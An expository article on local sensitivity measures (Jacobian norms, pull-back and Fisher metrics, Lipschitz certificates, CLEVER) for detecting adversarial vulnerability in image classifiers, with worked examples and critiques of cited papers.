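# Local sensitivity measures for finding adversarial vulnerability in neural network classifiers

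## What a local sensitivity measure is

A local sensitivity measure is a quantity calculated from the derivatives of a neural network at one particular input. It estimates how strongly small changes to that input affect the network's internal features or outputs. Most of the literature concerns image classifiers, which take a picture's pixel values and return one class from a fixed list. An attacker can often change the returned class by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Large derivatives ought to show where this can happen. If they do, a developer could use them to find fragile networks, fragile inputs and dangerous directions of change before anyone runs an attack.

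### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named these altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class, and they found a nearly identical, misclassified image for every sample they tried in every network they studied. Those networks are long out of date, but one comparison from the paper still shows that random noise is a poor test of the worst case, which is why the subject needs its own tools. The team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the results, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the targeted networks' accuracy to zero.

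The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the deliberate production of adversarial examples an evasion attack. In its image example, a person still recognises the altered picture as a member of the original class. A small change that alters the prediction but not the true class is a sensitivity-based adversarial example. An invariance-based adversarial example is the opposite error, in which the true class changes but the prediction does not.

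A norm measures the size of a change to an image, which gives "small" a definite meaning. The ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) use ℓ∞, which they describe as the most common choice, with a threshold of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level colour scale. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 is a change of size 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 1.74 in ℓ₂, while switching one value from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1 in both. Which change is bigger depends on the norm, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies one.

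### Two kinds of margin

It helps to split a classifier into two parts. The feature map h takes an input x to the activations of a chosen layer, usually the last one before the output. The final layer is linear and turns those features into one score per class, the logit:

fₖ(x) = wₖ·h(x) + bₖ

Here wₖ is the weight vector for class k and bₖ is a constant. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

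The logit margin is the predicted class's logit minus the next highest one, and computing it takes a single run of the network. The input margin is the size, in a stated norm, of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. The input margin determines whether an input is vulnerable. For example, if it is 0.02, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can succeed. But as Ngnawé and colleagues point out, computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks.

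The distance to a decision boundary is easy to compute in feature space. Because the final layer is linear, the boundary between classes i and j is flat there, and the Euclidean distance from a feature point to it is (fᵢ − fⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. If the weight vectors of all classes are equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance to the nearest such boundary. The feature map is the difficult part, because working out how far the input must move to shift the features by that distance requires derivatives.

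### From the Jacobian to the pull-back metric

The Jacobian J of the feature map at x is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per input value. Each entry gives the rate at which one feature changes as one input value changes. For a short step of length ε in a direction v, where v has length 1, the first-order expansion is

h(x + εv) − h(x) ≈ εJv

To find out how far the features move, take the squared length of both sides:

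‖h(x + εv) − h(x)‖² ≈ ε²(Jv)ᵀ(Jv) = ε²vᵀ(JᵀJ)v = ε²vᵀGv

The matrix G = JᵀJ is called the pull-back metric, a term from differential geometry, because it carries the ordinary distance between features back to the input. It assigns each small input change a length according to how far that change moves the features.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, state that the approximation's error shrinks faster than ε² as the step gets smaller. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, note that a network of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through, is exactly linear, apart from a constant, within a region around the input. For such a network, the formula has no error until the step crosses the region's border. Neither statement gives the size of the neighbourhood in which the formula is useful.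 Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces*, use the same construction between a middle layer and the output, and say explicitly that it carries no information about two distant points.

The eigenvectors of G are a set of perpendicular input directions. A small step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ moves the features by √λ times the length of the step, so the features move most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a null direction, along which the Jacobian predicts no movement.

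Null directions are normal. Szymkowiak and colleagues show that there are at least as many independent null directions as the number of input values minus the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 features in the layer they study, so at least 148,480 independent directions are null, more than 98% of the total. A zero eigenvalue describes only very small steps, and a longer step in the same direction may still change the features. Injectivity is a related but separate property of the whole feature map. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, and local measures can be misleading if the feature map isn't injective.

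The derivation also works if a researcher differentiates the logits or the class probabilities instead of the features. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) uses the class probabilities, with a metric suited to them. There are still null directions, because most networks have far fewer class probabilities than input values, as *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) points out.

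### A worked example

A toy network with two inputs and two features, h(x) = (3x₁, 0.5x₂), has a Jacobian with 3 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so G = diag(9, 0.25). The eigenvectors of G lie along the two coordinate axes. A step of length 0.1 moves the features by 0.3 along the first axis, 0.05 along the second, and about 0.22 halfway between them. A circle of small steps around the input becomes an ellipse in feature space, six times as long as it is wide.

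Now add a final layer with two classes, and let the difference between the two logits be

m(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1

The network predicts one class where m is positive and the other where m is negative. At the point (1, 0), the logit margin m is 2. The gradient of m is (3, 0.5), and its length, √9.25 ≈ 3.04, is the fastest rate at which m can fall per unit of movement. Because m is linear, dividing the margin by this rate gives the exact distance to the boundary, 2/√9.25 ≈ 0.66.

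Suppose the input is (0.4, 0) instead. The Jacobian, the metric and the gradient are the same as before, but the logit margin is now 0.2 and the boundary is only 0.066 away. A measure of slope alone gives both points the same score, although this one is ten times as close to the boundary. Vulnerability depends on margin divided by slope, so a measure of slope alone can also give different scores to equally vulnerable classifiers. For example, multiplying both logits by ten makes the slope of m and the logit margin ten times larger, but doesn't change any prediction or input margin.

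The right slope depends on the norm. If the attacker's budget is in ℓ∞, we divide by the sum of the absolute slopes, which is 3.5 here, so the distance at (1, 0) is 0.57. That sum can become very large in high dimensions. With 150,528 input values and a slope of only 0.001 for each, changing every value by 8/255, with the signs chosen to match, moves the output by about 4.7. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because of their linear nature. To the extent that they are right, it is sensible to use the first derivative to look for vulnerability.

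Real networks are nonlinear, so margin divided by slope only estimates the distance to the decision boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this estimate in an attack that replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves the input by the estimated distance, and repeats until the class changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the ratio for each rival class and moves toward the class with the smallest ratio. The nearest rival may not be the one with the second-highest logit. A rival that trails by 1 with a slope of 1 is an estimated distance of 1 away, while a rival that trails by 2 with a slope of 4 is only 0.5 away. The paper notes that this method is greedy and may miss the shortest route.

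### Comparing networks, ranking inputs and finding directions

People use sensitivity measures for three different jobs, and success at one is weak evidence for success at another.

One use of a local sensitivity measure is to compare whole networks, usually by averaging the measure over many test inputs. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) averages the size of the Jacobian over test points, and distinguishes its average-case question from the study of adversarial examples. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) averages the largest stretch factor between the input and a chosen layer over a thousand test images. Averages can hide the most vulnerable inputs. For example, suppose two networks both have a logit margin of 1 at each of ten inputs. Network A has a slope of 1 at every input, while network B has a slope of 0.5 at nine inputs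 and 4 at the tenth. B has the lower average slope, 0.85, but to first order it also has the most vulnerable input in either network, with a boundary 0.25 away.

Ranking inputs within one network is a separate task, which helps a developer decide which predictions to distrust. Ngnawé and colleagues observe that it may have little point for a fragile network in which every input lies close to a boundary. It becomes useful after adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the network's loss), because some inputs are then safe and others are not. Slope can fail completely at this task. In the toy network it is the same everywhere, so only the margin provides information for ranking inputs.

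A single number cannot identify the dangerous direction at a given input. For variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it, *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) uses the leading eigenvector of the pull-back metric, because a small step along it changes the code more than any other step of the same ℓ₂ length. In a classifier, the direction that changes the features most can differ from the shortest route to a decision boundary. At (1, 0) in the toy network, the leading eigenvector points along the first axis, while the shortest route to the boundary is about 9 degrees off that axis. If the final layer gave the first feature no weight, a step along the leading eigenvector would never change the prediction.

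An image may also have many adversarial directions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports a search that found 50 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions for each of 100 test images. A direction that is bad on average also need not be the worst one for any given image. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani state that the best single direction for a whole set of images scores no higher, on average, than directions chosen separately for each image.

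### Why not simply run an attack

A successful attack shows that an input is vulnerable by producing an adversarial example, and the size of the change is an upper limit on the input margin. A failed attack is only weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because the search may have missed one.

A weak attack can make a network look much more robust than a stronger attack would. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their method with the earlier fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in a direction set by the signs of the gradient. To fool GoogLeNet, an image classifier, their method needed an average change of 0.0019 of the image's length, while the older method needed 0.047. The older method therefore made the network look about 25 times as robust. On some datasets, it could not fool the network on every image, however large the step.

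Failures of this kind have also misled people building defences. NIST describes a history of researchers testing defences against relatively weak attacks and then publishing those defences, which stronger attacks later broke. A common reason is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are uninformative although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traces one case, in classifiers for voting data, to numerical rounding. The networks were so confident that rounding turned their gradients into zeros, which gave gradient-following attacks no direction to move in. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress an image before classifying it. One model had high robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size), but its accuracy collapsed once the attack took the defence into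 account.

The other reason is computation time. Robust accuracy is measured on a test set, and Ngnawé and colleagues stress that it doesn't show whether a network is robust on a new input in deployment. To find out, an operator would have to run the attacks again on that input or attempt formal verification, and both can be too slow for a system that must answer in real time.

A measure computed from derivatives at a single point takes less computation, but it can mislead in the same way. If rounding has set a gradient to zero, the attack fails and a sensitivity measure that uses this gradient is also zero, so the input appears safe whether or not it is. Even when the gradients are accurate, the slope can be gentle at the input and steep a short distance away. Guaranteeing a safe radius therefore requires a limit on the slope throughout a neighbourhood. The local Lipschitz constant provides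 this limit, as it is the largest rate at which an output can change anywhere in that neighbourhood.

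## How the main measures are calculated

The main local sensitivity measures all reduce the derivatives at one input to a single number, but they do so in different ways. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, with K rows (one per class) and d columns (one per input value). For a network that sorts 224 by 224 colour images into 1,000 classes, J has about 150 million entries, so most of the algorithms are designed to avoid computing the whole matrix.

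Standard machine-learning software can multiply by the Jacobian J in two ways, both of which take little compute. A backward pass takes a vector u of weights, one per logit, and returns uᵀJ, the derivative of the weighted sum of logits with respect to every input value. A forward-mode pass takes an input direction v and returns Jv, the rate at which each logit changes along v.

### The length of the loss gradient

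The measure that takes the least computation is the length of the loss gradient, which requires one forward pass and one backward pass. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, and the gradient is its derivative with respect to the input. The calculation needs a label, so in deployment, where the true class is unknown, an operator would have to use the predicted class. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, trace the idea to double backpropagation, a 1991 method that added the squared gradient to the training loss to improve accuracy on new data.

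The chain rule shows how this gradient depends on J:

∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The loss gradient is therefore a single sum of the rows of J, weighted by the entries of p − y, and it contains no information about any other combination of the rows. If the network assigns nearly all the probability to the labelled class, these weights are all close to zero, and the loss gradient is tiny even if J is large.

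Hoffman and colleagues encountered this with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a large number, the temperature, before softmax. Their network, trained at temperature 100, appeared robust against gradient-based attacks at temperature 1 but was fragile when they attacked it at temperature 100. The decision boundaries were the same in both tests, because changing the temperature doesn't change which class has the highest logit.

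A large loss gradient can also wrongly suggest vulnerability, because a change can raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a change a "pseudo-attack" in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. For example, if the probability of the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the prediction is still correct.

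### The Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm uses every row of J and needs no label. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of J are, in descending order, the factors by which J stretches small steps along the eigenvectors of G = JᵀJ. Their squares are the eigenvalues of G, and

‖J‖²_F = σ₁² + σ₂² + … = trace(G)

The exact calculation takes K backward passes, one per logit. For a feature map, it takes one pass per feature, or 2,048 for the ResNet-50 layer from the previous section.

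Random projections reduce the number of passes. The algorithm in Hoffman and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw K random numbers from a standard normal distribution and divide them by their joint length, which gives a random unit vector u.
2. Use one backward pass to compute uᵀJ.
3. Square the length of the result and multiply by K.
4. Repeat with n different random vectors and average the results.

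The estimate is correct on average because of symmetry. The squared entries of u add up to 1, so each one averages 1/K, and the product of two different entries averages zero. The average of ‖uᵀJ‖² is therefore ‖J‖²_F/K, and multiplying by K recovers the squared norm. (One formula in the paper omits the factor K, although the derivation and the algorithm include it.)

The typical error shrinks as 1/√n. Hoffman and colleagues found that one projection per image was enough for training. With batches of 100 handwritten digits, penalising the estimated norm gave almost the same network as penalising the exact norm, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already reported that using a random projection caused no loss of accuracy.

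These results don't carry over to ranking single inputs. In training, the errors for different images partly cancel, but a ranking needs an accurate score for each image. Suppose there are ten logits and J has only one non-zero singular value. The standard deviation of a single-projection estimate of ‖J‖²_F is then about 1.2 times the true value, and reducing it to 10% of the true value would take 150 projections. Ten backward passes would give the exact answer. Random projections save time here only when the number of outputs is large. With 1,000 logits, the same accuracy takes about 200 projections instead of 1,000 exact passes.

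Another estimate needs no derivatives. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) proposes adding Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation s to the input, measuring the squared change in the output, dividing by s², and averaging over many draws. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that this average tends to ‖J‖²_F as s goes to zero. In practice, s must be large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the change in the output, but small enough that the noisy inputs stay in the region where the linear approximation holds.

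Walker and colleagues also explain why J can be large at an input that the network has learned to classify correctly. In a ReLU network with no bias terms, the output at x is Jx. The components of J's rows perpendicular to x don't affect this product, so the training loss at x doesn't penalize them. They do affect the output when the input moves off the line through the origin and x. A Jacobian norm can therefore reveal sensitivity that accuracy on unaltered images does not.

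### The average direction and the worst direction

The Frobenius norm is closely related to the effect of random noise. If u is a random unit vector in the input space, the same symmetry argument gives

average of ‖Ju‖² = ‖J‖²_F / d

Suppose a network has 3,072 input values and its Jacobian has a single non-zero singular value of 10. If the network is linear over a step of length 1, the worst such step moves the output by 10, while a random one moves it by 10/√3072 ≈ 0.18 (root mean square), about 1/55 as far. The √3072 appears because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, the component of a random unit vector in d dimensions along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d. About 95% of random steps therefore move the output by less than 0.36, which is two standard deviations.

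The average also depends on the kind of noise. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani show that for random changes with mean zero and covariance matrix C, the expected squared movement is trace(CG). White noise weights all pixels equally and gives the Frobenius norm, up to a constant. Blur and lighting changes have different covariances, so two networks can rank differently under them than under white noise.

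The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value, σ₁. It equals the furthest that a step of length 1 can move the output, to first order. The spectral and Frobenius norms are often close. With r non-zero singular values,

‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ≤ √r ‖J‖₂

and r can't exceed the number of logits. For a ten-class network the two norms therefore differ by a factor of at most 3.2. The factor of 55 in the example comes from dividing by √d, so it separates random steps from worst-case steps, not one norm from the other. Walker and colleagues use the ratio ‖J‖²_F/‖J‖₂², which they call the effective rank, to measure how far the sensitivity is concentrated in one direction. A value of 1 means that a single direction accounts for all of it.

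### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the spectral norm and the worst direction together, without storing J:

1. Start with a random unit vector v in the input space.
2. Use a forward-mode pass to compute Jv. Its length is the current estimate of σ₁.
3. Use a backward pass to compute Jᵀ(Jv), which equals Gv.
4. Divide the result by its length to get the new v, and return to step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

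Each round multiplies the component of v along each eigenvector of G by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component along the leading eigenvector grows fastest. In the toy network of the previous section, G = diag(9, 0.25) and the true value is 3. Starting halfway between the two axes gives a first estimate of 2.15. One round makes the component along the first axis 36 times as large as the other, and the next estimate is 2.999.

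Convergence is slower when the two largest eigenvalues are similar. If the second is 90% of the first, it takes 44 rounds to shrink the unwanted part by a factor of 100. No unit vector can produce a movement larger than σ₁, so every estimate is at most σ₁, and stopping early makes a network look less sensitive than it is.

The spectral norm needs no label and takes two passes per round. It does not account for the logit margin. Like every measure at a single point, it does not measure the slope elsewhere in the neighbourhood, which Lipschitz bounds and the CLEVER score try to cover. The worst direction may also be harmless, because a step that raises all the logits equally can have a large ‖Jv‖ without changing the class probabilities or the prediction.

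### Input-space Fisher information

Input-space Fisher information avoids this last problem by measuring movement in the class probabilities. The starting point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

Let p be the probabilities at x and q the probabilities at x + δ. The divergence is zero when δ is zero. Its first-order term is also zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The leading term is therefore quadratic:

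KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = Σₖ pₖ (∇ log pₖ)(∇ log pₖ)ᵀ

F is the Fisher information matrix of the input. For a softmax classifier it has a simple form. The log-probability of class k is its logit minus a term that all classes share:

log pₖ = fₖ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇ log pₖ = ∇fₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ = Jᵀ(eₖ − p)

where eₖ is a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this into the definition of F gives

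F = Jᵀ [ Σₖ pₖ (eₖ − p)(eₖ − p)ᵀ ] J

Multiplying out the bracket produces diag(p), a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal, then −ppᵀ twice from the cross terms, and +ppᵀ once from the last term. The result is

F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

The matrix in the middle weights the rows of J according to the network's confidence. Multiplying it by a vector of ones gives zero, so a change that raises every logit equally has no effect on F. This also limits the matrix's rank to at most K − 1, so a ten-class network has at most nine non-zero Fisher eigenvalues, however many input values it takes.

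The usual sensitivity score is the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. Wei and colleagues show that, to second order, the largest KL divergence from a step of ℓ₂ length ε is (ε²/2)λ_max, and that this step lies along the corresponding eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues propose λ_max as a robustness score and bound it using the spectral norm of J. Their main theorem gives the bound as max pₖ(1 − pₖ)‖J‖₂², but their proof gives twice that value. The larger bound is correct. With two equally likely classes and J equal to the identity matrix, λ_max is 0.5, which exceeds the smaller bound of 0.25.

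### Computing the Fisher eigenvalue

The full matrix F is too large to store for big images. At 150,528 input values it has about 23 billion entries. One way around this uses the low rank of F. If Q is the matrix whose columns are the K gradients ∇ log pₖ, and Λ = diag(p), then F = QΛQᵀ. The much smaller K by K matrix

B = Λ^½ QᵀQ Λ^½

has the same non-zero eigenvalues. An eigenvector v of B becomes an eigenvector of F after multiplication by QΛ^½. This route takes K backward passes to obtain the gradients, followed by an ordinary eigenvalue calculation on a small matrix.

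Power iteration also works. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* computes the product of F with a direction v as Σₖ pₖ(∇ log pₖ · v)∇ log pₖ, which needs one gradient per class but never forms F. To save more time, it samples classes according to their probabilities, with about a fifth as many draws as there are classes. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, sampling reduced the time from about 48 seconds to 3 in that 2018 comparison. The factored form of F allows a faster exact method. Regardless of the number of classes, each iteration needs only one forward-mode pass to compute Jv, a multiplication by diag(p) − ppᵀ that takes almost no time, and one backward pass.

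Zhang and colleagues timed the algorithms on random matrices with 100,000 rows, so their times exclude the passes through a network. With ten classes, a direct eigenvalue calculation was fastest, taking 0.0016 seconds compared with 0.0136 for power iteration. With 10,000 classes, the direct calculation took 30 seconds and power iteration took 1.4.

Another of their algorithms tries many random vectors z and keeps the largest value of zᵀBz/zᵀz. This method suits the small matrix B because z has only K entries, so some random vectors are likely to lie near the leading eigenvector. If an auditor can query a network but can't access its gradients, the algorithm has to search the input space instead. For each random direction, it compares the log-probabilities a short distance forward and backward.

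For the image network ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 5.95 on medical images when the search uses gradients and 0.0056 when it does not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the scores are 0.73 and 0.0032. The estimates without gradients are hundreds of times too small, as expected from a random search for one direction among 150,528 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that both methods rank the two datasets in the same order, but agreement on the order of two items is weak evidence.

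### Why confidence can reverse the ranking

With two classes, the Fisher matrix simplifies further. Let g = f₁ − f₂ be the gap between the logits and p the probability of the first class. Then

F = p(1 − p) ∇g (∇g)ᵀ

and its only non-zero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇g‖². The squared slope matters, but so does p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and shrinks roughly as e^(−g) as the gap grows.

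This factor can reverse a ranking of inputs. The table compares two inputs to a two-class network, treating the predicted class as the label.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 14 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm of the gap | 100 | 1 |
| Loss-gradient norm | 0.00008 | 0.38 |
| Largest Fisher eigenvalue | 0.008 | 0.235 |
| Linear distance to the boundary | 0.14 | 0.5 |

B's Fisher eigenvalue is 28 times A's, which suggests that B is more sensitive. But the boundary is 0.14 away from A and 0.5 away from B, so an attacker who can move an input by at most 0.2 could change the prediction for A but not for B. The loss gradient also wrongly ranks B as more sensitive, by an even larger factor. Zhang and colleagues take a small Fisher value at a confident prediction as a sign that the region is stable and robust. Input A is a counterexample, because its Fisher value is small despite a very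 steep slope.

The quadratic approximation behind F fails here within a very short distance. If g is linear, the Fisher eigenvalue for A rises from 0.008 to about 9 halfway to the boundary and to 2,500 at the boundary. For a step of 0.14 toward the boundary, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.00008, but the true value is 0.69, about 8,500 times as large. Zhang and colleagues checked the approximation on trained networks and reported small errors, but they divided each error by λ_max instead of the KL divergence, so the ratios don't show how accurate the predicted divergence was.

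Sampling the classes makes the estimate worse. The second class at A has a probability of about 0.0000008, so only about one in 6,000 sets of 200 random draws would include it. That class contributes nearly all of F, and without it the estimate would be about a million times too small.

In the two-class case, the probability p and the eigenvalue together determine the linear distance to the boundary. The gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the squared slope is the eigenvalue divided by p(1 − p). In the common 32-bit floating-point format, this calculation fails once the gap exceeds about 17, because p rounds to exactly 1 and p(1 − p) becomes zero. It is safer to compute the gap and its slope directly from the logits and divide the gap by the slope, as in the previous section.

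### How the layer, the input scale and the norm change the number

The value of a sensitivity measure depends on which layer's output it is calculated from. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but makes the Jacobian of the feature map ten times as large. The Jacobian of the logits doesn't change, and neither does F. As *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* notes, F depends only on the output distribution, not on how the network represents it internally. This is an advantage when comparing networks with different architectures.

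The Jacobian of the probabilities also has this property, but it shrinks with confidence, as F does. In the two-class example, the slope of p is p(1 − p)‖∇g‖, which is 0.00008 at A and 0.235 at B. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* compared the logit and probability Jacobians as training penalties on 2,000 handwritten digits and found that the logit version gave somewhat better accuracy. This result doesn't show which layer gives better warning of an attack.

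The Fisher metric is proportional to the pull-back metric at a chosen layer when the noise in that layer's activations is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani consider an observer who sees the activations with added Gaussian noise of covariance Σ and has to tell two nearby inputs apart. The Fisher metric for this task is JᵀΣ⁻¹J, where J is now the Jacobian of that layer. For isotropic noise with variance σ², this equals JᵀJ/σ². It then has the same eigenvectors as the pull-back metric and, if σ² is the same for every input, ranks inputs in the same order. If the noise variance differs between activations, the two metrics are no longer proportional, because the Fisher metric gives less weight to the noisier activations.

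For softmax probabilities p, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ replaces Σ⁻¹ and varies with the input. The resulting distance is proportional to the Euclidean distance between logits only when all classes are equally likely, and even then, adding the same amount to every logit contributes nothing to it.

The measures also depend on the scale of the input. Hoffman and colleagues prepare digit images by subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel value and dividing by 0.3081. A derivative with respect to the original pixel is therefore 3.2 times as large as one with respect to the prepared value, and an eigenvalue of G or F is 10.5 times as large. If the original pixels ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to them would be 255 times smaller. These choices change the scores but not the network's behaviour, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same input scale.

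The metric can also use input coordinates other than pixels. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani calculate it for smooth deformations of an image by multiplying the Jacobian by the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the deformation. This measures sensitivity to those deformations only, so a network could score well and still be fragile to changes in individual pixels.

The Frobenius norm, the spectral norm and λ_max all assume an ℓ₂ attack budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the slope of a single output is the sum of the absolute derivatives, as in the toy network. With 3,072 input values, that sum can differ by a factor of up to 55 between two gradients of the same ℓ₂ length. For a Fisher matrix F, Wei and colleagues build an ℓ∞ step δ from the signs of the leading eigenvector's entries. This step maximizes δᵀFδ when F has only one non-zero eigenvalue, as it does with two classes. With more classes,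 another pattern of signs may give a larger value.

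## What can be proved from local slopes

The slope at a single input can't guarantee a safe distance, but a local Lipschitz constant can.

### The Lipschitz-margin guarantee

Take an input x₀ that the network assigns to class c, and let g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be the lead of class c over a rival class j. Suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere in a ball of radius R around x₀. Then for any change δ that stays inside the ball,

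g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L, so class j can't overtake class c within that distance. The slope may be steeper outside the ball, so the proof can't extend beyond R, and the certified radius is

min( g(x₀)/L, R )

When there are several rival classes, we calculate this radius for each one and keep the smallest. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states the guarantee for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including ℓ₂ and ℓ∞.

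We can get L from the gradients of g. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, gives a short proof. By the mean value theorem, the change in g between x₀ and x₀ + δ equals the dot product of δ and the gradient at some point on the straight line between them. That line lies inside the ball, so the gradient there is at most as long as the longest gradient in the ball. We measure length in ℓ₂ for an ℓ₂ budget, and add up the absolute derivatives for an ℓ∞ budget, as in the toy network. The length of the longest gradient in the ball is therefore a valid L. It is also the smallest valid one, according to a standard lemma in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). ReLU networks have corners where the gradient doesn't exist, but the argument still works there with one-sided derivatives.

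L must bound the slope over the whole ball, and the slope at the centre can be far below that bound. Suppose the margin g is 2 everywhere within 0.1 of x₀, then falls by 100 per unit of distance in some direction v. It reaches zero after another 0.02, so the class changes at a distance of 0.12. The gradient is zero throughout the flat region, so dividing the margin by the slope at x₀, or by the largest slope sampled from that region, would put the boundary infinitely far away.

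The guarantee is correct here for both of the balls below, but the larger ball gives a weaker certificate. If R is 0.1, L is zero and the certified radius is the cap, 0.1. If R is 0.15, the ball includes the steep region, so L is 100 and the certified radius is 2/100 = 0.02. This is only a sixth of the real distance because the formula applies the steepest slope in the ball all the way from x₀.

The slope at the centre can contribute to a proof if we also know how quickly the slope can change. Let b be the length of the gradient at x₀, and let a be the largest curvature in the ball, measured by the spectral norm of the matrix of second derivatives. Then g can't reach zero before the distance r at which g(x₀) − br − ½ar² = 0, which gives

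r = ( −b + √(b² + 2a·g(x₀)) ) / a

Weng and colleagues derive this second-order bound for networks with smooth activation functions. It doesn't apply to the example above, because the slope jumps from 0 to 100 at a corner. Rounding the corner over a distance of 0.001 would make the curvature 100,000 and the certified radius about 0.006, smaller than the first-order radius of 0.02.

### Estimating the steepest slope with CLEVER

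Finding the longest gradient in a ball means searching thousands of dimensions, even for small images. Weng and colleagues propose to estimate it from random samples. Their score is called CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, and the calculation for one input and one rival class is as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input. The experiments use a radius of 5.
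2. At each point, use a backward pass to compute the gradient of g, and keep only the greatest length.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide g(x₀) by this estimate and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

Step 4 relies on extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of a random sample converges to a distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper limit, which suits a quantity that can't exceed L. The largest sampled gradient will usually be somewhat below the true maximum, and the fitted upper limit is an attempt to correct for this.

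CLEVER loses much of the speed that made local measures attractive. With these settings it computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, while the attack that Weng and colleagues used for comparison ran for 1,000 iterations on ImageNet images.

The team tested whether the maxima fit a reverse Weibull distribution and, for nearly all images, could not reject the fit. But a good fit to the sampled maxima is no evidence about a steep region that no sample reached. In the example above, with 3,072 input values and a ball of radius 1, the component of a random point along v has a standard deviation of about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018. A sample reaches the steep region only if this component is more than 5.5 standard deviations above zero, and the chance that even one of 512,000 samples does so is below 1%. CLEVER would therefore almost always give the maximum score of 1, about eight times the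 true distance of 0.12. With a radius of 5, about 13% of the samples would reach the steep region and the score would be 0.02, which is safely below the true distance, but an operator who doesn't know where the slope changes can't tell which radius to choose.

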